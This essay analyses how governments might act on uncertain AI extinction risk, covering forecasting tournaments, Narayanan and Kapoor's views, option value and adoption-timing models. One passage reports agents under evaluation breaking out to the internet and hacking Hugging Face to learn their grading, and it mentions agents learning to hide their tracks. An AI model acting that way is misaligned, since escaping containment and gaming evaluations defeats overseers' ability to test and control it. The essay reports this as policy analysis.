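A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by counting similar events in the past. Car insurers do this, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

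A forecaster can derive a probability from a trusted theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would need to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

That leaves judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament of 2022, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, then gave these estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

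| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' and superforecasters' medians differ about eightfold. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise a wider gap, at least a hundredfold, between the experts' 75th percentile and the superforecasters' 25th. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others. A follow-up study traced many disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

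Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. That is plausible, but it isn't enough to work out how far to lower the numbers.

Defenders of forecasting reply that calling a risk "negligible" instead of giving a number is still an estimate, but a vaguer one that readers will interpret in different ways. Numbers also let people see opinions change. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at about 70% on 11 February 2022, when some commentators were still denying that it would happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. But those forecasters could follow troop movements and had an answer within weeks, so their success is little evidence that forecasts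 of extinction are reliable. The argument about vagueness is stronger, because a government that ignores a number still has to decide how seriously to take the risk.

### Can a track record expose exaggerated risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that success on other questions cannot make someone's extinction estimate trustworthy. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One reports it exactly. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Each answers a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

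The first forecaster is clearly better, but we would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing this in their scores under the logarithmic rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability each forecaster gave to what happened. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, we would need about a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a systematic exaggeration of rare risks.

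That conclusion is too strong. The number is so large because an overall score mixes rare events with common ones. Only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and luck on the rest hides the difference. The difference is much easier to detect by looking only at the events that a forecaster rated at 1%. If she was right, about three in every 300 should happen, whereas almost certainly none would if their true chances were one in a million. If 1% was right, the probability that none of the 300 would happen is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Several hundred such forecasts would therefore be enough to reveal a gross exaggeration.

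This check would still need many more questions to distinguish a probability of one in 10,000 from one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection to track records is harder to answer, because the check can't show that someone who is good at judging the risk of rare coups or epidemics is also good at judging the risk from AI.

They also argue that scoring rules encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the upper end of her range. More precisely, as they explain in a note, she gets the best expected score by reporting the mean. If she thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, she should report about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure but about 5,000 times the lower one. Reporting the mean isn't an error, though,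 when someone has to act on the number, as with the houses that might have bad wiring.

### Justifying a restriction to people who reject the forecast

The political part of the argument is that a state shouldn't limit freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It would still apply even if the estimates were somewhat better. Suppose a government forbids a company to publish an AI model, and the company's owners ask why. The answer "some experts put the chance of extinction at 3%" gives them no reasons they can examine, and a forecaster whose number came from intuition may be unable to supply any.

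But people who fear AI can make a similar demand. If a developer's work might kill them, they can ask why the government lets it continue on the equally controversial belief that it won't. The usual liberal answer is that state coercion needs a justification and private conduct doesn't. There is an old exception for private conduct that endangers others, which is why governments can ban drunk driving, and accident statistics support that ban. So the dispute is about how much evidence of danger a government needs before it can treat a private activity as a threat to others.

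Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. They say they would examine low estimates just as closely if someone used them to justify limiting freedom. A reader of Astral Codex Ten called this "null hypothesis football", because each side can treat its own assumption, safety or danger, as the default until someone disproves it. Uncertainty alone can't determine who should get the benefit of the doubt. Criminal courts give it to the defendant because they consider convicting an innocent person worse than freeing a guilty one. Drug regulators withhold it from the manufacturer for a similar reason, since untested drugs have harmed people.

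A government can also justify some rules without mentioning extinction. Kolt (2024) argues for regulation because leading AI companies are under pressure to outpace their rivals and are unlikely to bear the full social cost of harm from their products, so they spend too little on safety. Someone who thinks extinction is impossible could accept this argument. It works best for rules, such as making developers liable for damage, that address harms people already recognise, and much less well for a ban on developing more capable AI.

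### Uncertainty about what a restriction would do

In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor said that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. Readers of their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anybody can be confident that a restriction would raise it. Another reader pointed out that the downsides of restriction might be enormous and are just as uncertain.

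A third comment went further, arguing that a government needs to know what difference a measure would make, which it can't learn from the probability of extinction. For an asteroid, you can estimate the risk if nobody acts and then how much a deflection mission would lower it. That baseline is unclear for AI, because developers already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them.

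The comment's point can be put as a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster, *r* the share of that risk which a measure would remove, *L* the loss if the disaster happens, and *C* the cost of the measure. If expected losses are what matters, the measure is worthwhile when:

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a restriction costs $1 trillion, and extinction would be a loss of $8,000 trillion, or $1 million for each of 8 billion people. (Any such price is arbitrary.) The table shows how high the risk must be to justify the restriction, and whether the two medians from the 2022 tournament are high enough.

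| Share of the risk removed | Risk needed to justify the cost | AI experts' median, 3% | Superforecasters' median, 0.38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.125% | high enough | high enough |
| 1% | 1.25% | high enough | too low |
| 0.1% | 12.5% | too low | too low |

The eightfold disagreement between the groups matters only in the middle row. Uncertainty about how well the restriction works can matter far more. If the restriction backfires, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, no estimate of the risk would justify it.

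Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for extinction. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. Once the loss is large enough, a made-up probability of 1% can justify stopping AI development altogether. This is a fair warning about the top row, where even a small, invented *p* can lead to a drastic conclusion. But refusing to calculate doesn't help the government decide which measures to reject. Narayanan and Kapoor propose choosing policies that would help across a range of risk estimates and would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. They explicitly reject doing nothing. One reader accepted the proposal but asked that the policies also be good enough if the risk turns out to be high, which is a harder condition to meet.

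### Narayanan and Kapoor since 2024

Narayanan and Kapoor set out a fuller alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its largest effects to take decades. They argue that governments should make reducing uncertainty a major aim of policy and build resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They also warn that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, part of their case is that even if the danger is real, preparations made today will turn out to have been aimed at the wrong target. The reviewer adds that their argument is directed only at safety laws they see as overly aggressive, which leaves room for laws on deepfakes,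 lost jobs and other harms from current or near-future AI.

The argument for restraint also depends on the forecast that change will be slow enough for governments to respond to problems as they appear. Narayanan and Kapoor say they describe the median outcome and haven't tried to put probabilities on it. The median isn't enough to support the argument, because it would barely reflect a 20% chance of much faster change, and that 20% may account for most of the danger.

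*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputed Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to hospitals and courts, which still rely on decades-old statistical methods for decisions about people. The paper argued that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve an AI tool for detecting sepsis, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The paper also objected to setting aside "speculative" risks and to not preparing for distant ones.

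Another critic argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that superintelligent AI may bring changes too great for the comparison with normal technology to hold. The comparison is also in some tension with Narayanan and Kapoor's first essay, in which they denied that we can learn anything from past technologies about the chance of losing control of AI. They can reply that they use history only as a guide to how fast people adopt new tools. But then the history of electricity gives us little reassurance about losing control.

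The journalist Derek Thompson argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. The Knight First Amendment Institute's May 2026 paper *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* responds that precaution against harm that hasn't happened yet is sometimes warranted, but needs a stronger justification than action against demonstrated harm. That justification should be stronger still if a measure restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making laws.

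Their main precedent is encryption. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software and wanted guaranteed access to private messages, arguing that criminals would otherwise escape the law. Courts and later officials rolled the restrictions back, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. This is a good example of a damaging restriction based on a feared harm. But it is one case, and they admit that Americans accepted wider government surveillance after terrorists began to use dynamite. They argue more directly that adversaries can match the best AI systems within months, so restrictions can delay the spread of dangerous abilities only briefly. That is an estimate of *r*, which could change with new evidence about how quickly rivals catch up.

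By then they had attached some conditions to their public position. In an interview that year, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan called existential threats one of several "valid things to worry about", though he expected bottlenecks to slow AI's effects. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said the framework holds unless there is a future discontinuity, for example from AI systems that improve themselves. The AI Futures Project expects AI systems to begin improving themselves within about ten years, but it predicts very fast growth rather than a sudden jump.

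A series of incidents then occurred at OpenAI and Anthropic. In the best known, hundreds of OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. In September, Narayanan and Kapoor published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* in AI as Normal Technology. They acknowledged that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

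They think events also supported their expectation that warnings will come before disasters. The agents' behaviour became widely known while they were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm. This is some evidence for that expectation, but weaker than it looks, because incidents that nobody noticed can't appear on the list. Agents that learn to hide their tracks would leave fewer warnings.

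Narayanan and Kapoor now call for urgent action on cyberattacks, though they say they can't be certain how AI will affect the balance between attackers and defenders. They also want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. So they don't treat uncertainty as a general reason to wait. They support acting on an uncertain danger when they can identify how it would arise and have seen some evidence of it, and they still prefer measures against specific risks to limits on AI as a whole.

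### Doubt as a delaying tactic

Companies have sometimes demanded certainty because they knew it would take a long time to reach. In January 1954, American tobacco companies published an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, saying there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and promising to support research. In 1969, an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". A US federal judge ruled in 2006 that the companies had for decades deceived the public about the dangers of smoking.

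Oil companies did something similar with climate forecasts. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared projections made by Exxon's own scientists between 1977 and 2003 with later temperatures and found that most were accurate. In public, the company stressed how uncertain climate models were.

Freudenburg, Gramling and Davidson (2008), in *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)*, explain why demanding certainty works as a tactic against regulation. Most scientific findings are probabilistic, so opponents who can stop an agency from regulating until the evidence is unambiguous can defeat most regulations, or delay them for decades while the profitable activity continues. They can do this without better evidence than the other side, as long as they get the benefit of the doubt. Suppose that ten products are each 80% likely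 to be harmful. An agency that requires 95% certainty will restrict none of them, although about eight are probably harmful.

Cowen and the tobacco companies both use uncertainty to argue for leaving an activity alone. That resemblance isn't evidence of bad faith. The case against the tobacco companies rests on documents showing that what they told the public differed from what they knew. Without such evidence, we know only that the argument suits somebody, and it can still be correct. For example, companies that wanted to sell encryption opposed controls on it, and the controls were still a mistake.

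Motives matter more when outsiders can't check a claim. Outsiders can judge an AI company's logical objection to a regulation on its merits, but they must partly trust its assurance that internal tests found nothing worrying. It also helps to see what people do as evidence accumulates. Someone who honestly doubts a danger can usually say what would change her mind, and has no reason to obstruct research that might change it. Narayanan and Kapoor do well by this standard because they made predictions, admitted several errors within months of the incidents and want more transparency from AI companies. A company that quotes their doubts about forecasts while keeping its own safety data secret does less well.

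The evidence also differs. When the tobacco companies placed their advertisement, researchers had already linked smoking to lung cancer in studies of patients, and the companies were casting doubt on those measurements. Nobody has measurements of human extinction caused by AI, so scepticism about a 3% estimate is easier to defend than scepticism about the harm from smoking was in 1954. The comparison is closer for hacking by AI agents, which has already happened.

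### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, which about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden advance may leave society unprepared or make the risk impossible to reduce. *Radical Optionality* also warns that delaying AI policy in general has risks, even though uncertainty makes delay tempting.

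The severity of the dilemma depends on the harm. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice, a government can wait for complaints and then write a rule. It can't rely on that approach if the harm is permanent or spreads faster than the government can respond. Whether it would learn enough by waiting to justify the risk is a question about the value of information.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object to calls for holding AI regulation to a very high standard of evidence. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that such a standard leads governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study. They also note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used similar language to delay regulation. They propose that regulation should first aim to produce the missing evidence, and list 15 goals for doing so. These include requiring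 developers to report incidents and document their work, and protecting employees who reveal dangers.

This comes close to Narayanan and Kapoor's call for governments to reduce uncertainty, although the two groups disagree about how much the existing evidence can support. Such rules limit companies' freedom a little, and a government can justify them to someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely, because the information is useful either way. They also address the companies' control of much of the evidence, which ordinary research can't overcome, as METR found when Anthropic cut its report. A government that waits for better public evidence is partly waiting for the companies to decide what to release.

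## When does the prospect of learning more justify waiting?

Waiting for better evidence makes sense if the evidence could change the decision and is likely to arrive before the harm does. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. They have used the idea to argue both against damaging the environment and against spending money too early to protect it.

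### A dam and a factory

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a wild area whose value is still unknown when development would be permanent. Suppose a dam would bring benefits of 50. The valley it would flood is equally likely to be worth 90 or nothing, and a survey will show which in a few years. The valley is worth 45 on average, so building now gains 5 on average. A government that waits will build only if the valley turns out to be worthless, so it will gain 50 half the time, or 25 on average, minus the cost of the delay. Waiting is therefore better if the delay costs less than 20.

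This holds even if the government doesn't dislike risk, as long as it recognises that it can build a dam later but can't restore a flooded valley. The French economist Claude Henry made a similar argument in the same year.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A company that builds a factory can't get most of its money back if demand is lower than expected, so it may do better to wait even if the factory would probably be profitable. Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that the two kinds of option value differ slightly. Arrow and Fisher's version measures what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait, while Dixit and Pindyck's measures the net gain from waiting. If the delay costs 4 in the dam example, Arrow and Fisher's value is 20 and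 Dixit and Pindyck's is 16.

Protecting the environment can also require spending that can't be recovered, such as on filters for a power station. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* describes how permanent damage favours a stricter or earlier policy, while unrecoverable costs favour a weaker or later one. According to the economist Charles Sims, sunk costs often have the larger effect, though he revisits that result for cases where pollution could pass a tipping point. The irreversibility of a decision therefore doesn't show whether to act or wait. Publishing an AI model is irreversible because the company can't recall the copies, but shutting down a research programme may be irreversible too, because the government may not be able to reassemble its staff.

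### A safeguard that costs more later

Suppose a government can buy a safeguard against some danger for 10. There is a 30% chance that the danger is real, in which case it will cause damage of 100 unless the safeguard is in place. If the government waits, it will learn whether the danger is real and can then buy the safeguard for 12. But if the danger is real, there is a chance *q* that the damage will occur before the government can buy the safeguard.

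Acting now costs 10. Waiting costs nothing if the danger is unreal. If it is real, the government loses 100 with probability *q* and otherwise pays 12:

expected cost of waiting = 0.3 × [100*q* + 12(1 − *q*)] = 3.6 + 26.4*q*

This is less than 10 only if *q* is below about 24%.

If waiting reveals nothing and the government buys the safeguard later anyway, waiting costs at least 12, so the government should act at once. It starts out equally ignorant in both cases, which differ only in whether an answer arrives in time. When *q* is 10%, waiting costs about 6.2 with an answer and 14.6 without one, so the government should wait only if it has at least a 55% chance of getting an answer.

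Being more uncertain doesn't strengthen the case for waiting. If the chance that the danger is real rises from 30% to 50%, where a yes-or-no question is most uncertain, waiting is better only if *q* is below 9%. If the chance instead falls to 15%, which is less uncertain than 30%, waiting is better for *q* up to 62%.

The answer also depends on what the government can undo:

| Change to the example | Waiting is cheaper if *q* is below |
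|---|---|
| No change | 24% |
| The government gets 8 back if the danger proves unreal | 3% |
| The government can repair 60 of the 100 in damage | 76% |
| The later safeguard costs 30 instead of 12 | 5% |

If the government can recover most of the safeguard's cost, it has little reason to delay. If it can repair most of the damage, it has little reason to hurry. (The example caps the damage at 100. Losses without a clear ceiling raise further problems.)

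The same question arises in climate policy. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes a climate model in which waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly. Slow learning and fast-approaching tipping points favour early action.

The government may also be able to pay for an answer instead of waiting for one. If it could find out today whether the danger is real, it would buy the safeguard only if it were needed, and would spend 3 on average instead of 10. An immediate answer is therefore worth up to 7.

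### Evidence that can't tell the models apart

Waiting helps less when the doubt is about which model is right, because more data of the same kind may fit every model. In the storage device example, a forecaster who doubted the steady pace needed six years of on-schedule progress to change her mind. If she has to decide in year three, waiting for more progress data is nearly useless. She might learn more from a laboratory study of how close the material is to its physical limits, because the two models already imply different answers to that question.

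Tests can have a similar blind spot. Suppose the government in the safeguard example waits for a test that never gives a false alarm but detects only half of real dangers, perhaps because it covers only the kinds of failure engineers already know about. A clean result lowers the chance of danger from 30% to about 18%. The expected damage is then about 18, so the government should still pay 12 for the safeguard. It gains nothing by waiting, because it would buy the safeguard whatever the test showed.

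The test would have to find more than about 68% of real dangers for a clean result to change the decision, and about 76% for waiting to be cheaper than acting now, even if no harm could occur in the meantime. Repeating the test wouldn't help because it would miss the same dangers every time, so the government would need a different kind of test.

### Paying to postpone a choice

People will sometimes pay to wait for news that seems unlikely to change what they do. In 1992, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students to imagine that they had just taken a difficult exam and could now buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii, decline it, or pay a non-refundable $5 to keep the offer open for a couple of days.

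| What students knew | Bought the holiday | Declined | Paid $5 to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| They had passed | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| They had failed | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| The result would come before the extended offer ended | 32% | 7% | 61% |

Most students who knew their exam result bought the holiday, whether they had passed or failed, but most who didn't know it paid to wait. Tversky and Shafir argued that a student who passes can buy the holiday as a reward and one who fails can buy it as a consolation, but one who doesn't know the result has no clear reason to buy. *Paying For Confidence* suggests that these different reasons may have led students to think, wrongly, that the result would change their choice.

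The numbers don't prove that 61% of the students were irrational. About 30% paid to wait even when they knew the result, so they must have had another motive. Each student also saw only one version, so some may have wanted the holiday only after passing, and others only after failing.

FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Ziano and colleagues in 2021. With 890 participants, they found a slightly stronger effect for the holiday than the original did, 0.30 against 0.22, on a scale where zero means that knowing the result made no difference. They didn't reproduce the 1992 finding about gambling.

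An experiment about an imaginary holiday is weak evidence about how governments behave, but officials can easily check whether they are making the same mistake. Before postponing a decision to wait for another study, they can write down which results would change their choice. If they can't name any, the study is not a reason to wait.

### Adopting a technology slowly

The best-known economic argument for adopting AI slowly is in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024). In the paper's model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster that harms every sector using it, and the damage is greater if the technology has become more capable. Some sectors will be unable to switch back.

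In their numerical example, the chance that there will ever be a disaster starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors that have adopted the technology can't abandon it.

Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. After 20 quiet years the chance has fallen from 20% to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Society learns this simply by waiting, whether or not anybody uses the technology. A sector should adopt when:

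α*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη × [*Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) − (α − δ)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is the extra output from adopting now. *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from adopting too early. μ is the current chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket contains the long-run loss to a sector that is stuck, where δ is the damage, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are the growth rates of the two technologies.

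If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, then under the formula the least dangerous sectors adopt the new one after about 18 years, and full adoption takes about 40. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, the least dangerous sectors adopt it sooner, after about nine years, but full adoption takes almost 60. Full adoption takes longer because a faster-improving technology would do more damage in a disaster. Delay also matters less, because at a 4% discount rate, output that grows by 3.8% a year loses little value when postponed.

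Several assumptions push the result towards delay. The two technologies start out equally good, so adopting at once would gain nothing. The 20% is double the median answer in a survey about existential risk from AI. The growth rates come from a forecast of productivity up to 2040. The advice to go slowly therefore depends partly on long-range forecasts.

Acemoglu and Lensman say that faster adoption could be better if regulation or something else prevented misuse. Early use might also help people learn about the risks, which would favour trying the technology in a few sectors. If the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output, adoption should still be gradual, but it should be faster when the technology improves faster.

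Their planner also knows how long a disaster would typically take to appear. If the average were a century instead of 20 years, 40 quiet years would lower the chance of a disaster only from 20% to about 14%. If the danger began only once the technology passed some level of capability, quiet years before then would not be evidence of safety. A long quiet period should therefore reassure people only if they have a good model of when trouble would have appeared.

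### Learning by using

People may discover some of a technology's harms only by using it. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that this can reverse the case for delay. Suppose that full adoption brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods, with a 26% chance that it also causes damage of 40 per period. The expected damage is 10.4 per period, which exceeds the benefit of 10, so without any chance to learn, nobody should adopt the technology.

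But suppose that using the technology everywhere for one period reveals whether it is harmful. If society can then abandon it, full adoption is worth about 6.3 over the two periods, counting the second at 90%. If society can't abandon it, full adoption is worth about −0.8, and the best choice is to adopt the technology in just under half the economy, which is worth about 1.2. If the technology is harmful, a trial of this size reveals the harm almost half the time and does less damage than full adoption would.

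Gans argues that laboratory tests can reveal a technology's direct effects but not those that appear once people change their behaviour in response. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and still do harm once everyone uses it. Running the trial for longer wouldn't reveal the harm, because the trial leaves out part of what determines the outcome.

Companies face a smaller version of this choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can deploy AI, run a pilot or wait. If the firm waits, it keeps its options open but learns nothing about using AI in its own organisation. A pilot lets it learn this without fully committing.

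Learning by using has a serious drawback, known as the Collingridge dilemma after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments could control it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, people and businesses depend on it, and controlling it has become slow and expensive. In the safeguard example, the later price may therefore be far above 12. If it is above about 33, waiting costs more than acting now even if the danger can't strike first.

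The dilemma doesn't justify early restrictions in general, because an early rule may target the wrong harm and be just as hard to remove. Collingridge advised favouring choices that people can correct later. Gans similarly suggests funding alternative AI designs, so that people can switch if the dominant one proves harmful. He cites nuclear power as a warning, because military needs shaped its early designs more than safety or efficiency did.

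In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both through use and through the passage of time. They note that some side effects become visible only after enough time has passed, however widely people use the technology. They propose that a regulator cap how far a company can scale up a technology in each period, and adjust the cap as she learns more. She sets it where she would stop if she controlled the technology herself. A company with private evidence of danger can stay below the cap.

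They prove that this rule gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and however much of the harm to others it ignores. But the guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in the regulator's own model. She calculates the cap from her odds that the technology is dangerous and her beliefs about what future evidence might show, so if those are badly wrong, the cap will be too.

### How much safety a pause would buy

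A pause can also give researchers time to make a technology safer. How long the pause should last then depends on how quickly their work reduces the danger.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares deciding when to launch superintelligence to a patient deciding when to have risky surgery. Waiting may make the operation safer, but the patient could die of the disease first. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives people more expected years of life whenever the risk that it kills everyone is below about 97%, because 3% of 1,400 is roughly 40.

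Once delay is possible, both very fast and very slow safety progress generally favour an early launch, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is fast and achieves little if it is slow. Longer delays are worthwhile when progress is moderate. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before launching it, because researchers learn most once they can study the real system. He adds that safety tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

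These conclusions depend heavily on whose lives count. Bostrom considers only people already alive, and he notes that his 2003 work found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if future generations count too.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay AI development by no more than a year. In Gan's scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed, so the regulator can let it take at most 30. Without protection, the final model's monthly risk would be about 57 times the ceiling. Reducing it to the ceiling would take about 17 months if all computing power went to safety research. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, this would take about 34 months, and no policy could keep both promises.

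Gan's inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, so his figures illustrate the problem rather than measure it. The regulator also faces model uncertainty, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, and the regulator has to commit to a rule before it finds out.

Gan and Bostrom also differ over when the danger begins. Bostrom's main model puts the AI risk at launch, which makes a late pause attractive. Gan counts a risk for every month that a capable model exists, and another for each step to a stronger one. He accepts that later safety research may be more productive, but a late pause can't undo a risk that people have already run. OpenAI's agents carried out the break-in at Hugging Face during an evaluation, which supports his assumption that harm can start before launch.

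## Does a wider range of possible outcomes call for more caution?

Some economists and climate researchers argue that a wider range of possible outcomes is itself a reason for caution, even if the best estimate stays the same. Their argument depends on how quickly harm increases as outcomes become more extreme.

Suppose harm grows with the square of some quantity, such as how far the planet warms. If the quantity is certain to be 3, the harm is 9. If it is equally likely to be 1 or 5, its average is still 3, but the average harm rises to 13, because the bad outcome adds 16 to the harm and the good one removes only 8. A curve that keeps getting steeper like this is convex, and spreading the possibilities around the same average then always raises the average harm, a rule known as Jensen's inequality. For a square, the increase equals the variance, which here is 4.

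### Uncertain warming

Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, use this argument against people who cite uncertainty as a reason not to cut emissions. They simulated the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which averaged about 3 °C, and set damage equal to the square of the warming. When they raised the standard deviation from 0.5 to 2.5 °C, the average damage rose from 9.27 to 14.83, in arbitrary units, and the chance of more than 5 °C of warming rose from 0.06% to 14.5%.

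The chance of less than 2 °C of warming, which looks fairly safe, also rose, from about 1% to 42.5%. The average damage still went up because the bad outcomes became so much worse.

The square is only an illustration, but the damage formulas in climate economics curve the same way. William Nordhaus, the economist who created DICE, has favoured one that puts the damage from 3 °C of warming at 1.8% of world output. For an even chance of 1 °C or 5 °C, it gives an average of 3.2%. Lewandowsky and colleagues add that discounting future losses doesn't reverse the result, because a more sensitive climate would also warm faster, so the larger damage would come sooner.

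Sea walls are a practical example. If the sea is certain to rise by half a metre, a town can keep its risk of flooding constant by raising its walls by half a metre. If half a metre is instead a mean estimate with a standard deviation of 0.36 metres, the town has to raise them by about a metre. In the usual statistical model of extreme sea levels, each extra centimetre of sea level multiplies the expected number of floods by the same factor, so a rise above the estimate adds more floods than a rise below it by the same amount prevents.

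Lewandowsky and colleagues show that greater uncertainty is a reason for more concern about emissions if the average warming stays the same. Their conclusion that any appeal to uncertainty is such a reason goes too far. If damage is the square of the warming, an even chance of 0 or 4 degrees is much less certain than a definite 3 degrees, but the average damage is 8 instead of 9. Someone who calls a climate model unreliable often suspects that it exaggerates the warming, and so disputes the average.

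The curve also has to keep getting steeper. If 9 is the largest possible loss, an outcome of 5 does no more damage than an outcome of 3. An even chance of 1 or 5 then gives an average loss of 5, which is less than the loss of 9 from a certain outcome of 3.

### Benefits can be convex too

Suppose that a technology's harm equals the square of its capability, and its benefit is 1.5 times that square. If its capability is certain to be 3, its net benefit is 13.5 − 9, or 4.5. If its capability is equally likely to be 1 or 5, its expected net benefit is 19.5 − 13, or 6.5. The uncertainty raises the expected harm by 4 but the expected benefit by 6, which makes the technology more attractive.

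Option value has a similar effect. If a funder can cheaply drop a research project once a bad result is clear, a wider range of possible results makes the project more attractive, because she keeps the larger gains and avoids most of the larger losses.

Even in climate economics, greater aversion to risk doesn't always justify a higher carbon price. Cai describes a version of DICE with random shocks to economic growth, where more risk aversion lowers the best carbon price under some assumptions and raises it under others. Part of the reason may be that damage in DICE is a share of output. Cutting emissions therefore brings the largest benefits in futures where people are already rich, which makes it poor insurance against slow growth. When the model instead includes an irreversible change such as the collapse of an ice sheet, more risk aversion raises the price in every such example Cai reviews.

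### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009) took the case for caution much further in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. According to his "dismal theorem", the expected loss from a possible catastrophe has no upper limit under certain assumptions.

He begins with the common assumption that extra consumption matters more to people the poorer they are. If *C* is consumption, with today's level set to 1, the value of a small increase is *C*^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, a typical figure, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved.

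Suppose next that the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve with average μ and a known standard deviation *s*. The average value of extra consumption in the future is then finite:

E[*C*^(−η)] = exp(−ημ + ½η²*s*²)

But researchers have to estimate *s* from a limited number of observations, so large values remain possible. Averaging over bell curves of different widths produces a distribution with "fat" tails, in which extreme outcomes are much more likely than under a single bell curve. The probability that consumption falls to e^(−*y*) of today's level shrinks only in proportion to 1/*y*^(*n*+*k*) when *y* is large, where *n* is the number of observations and *k* represents the strength of earlier knowledge.

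Meanwhile, the value of extra consumption grows as e^(η*y*). An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the average is infinite however many observations there are, although more observations raise the value of *y* at which the exponential overtakes the power.

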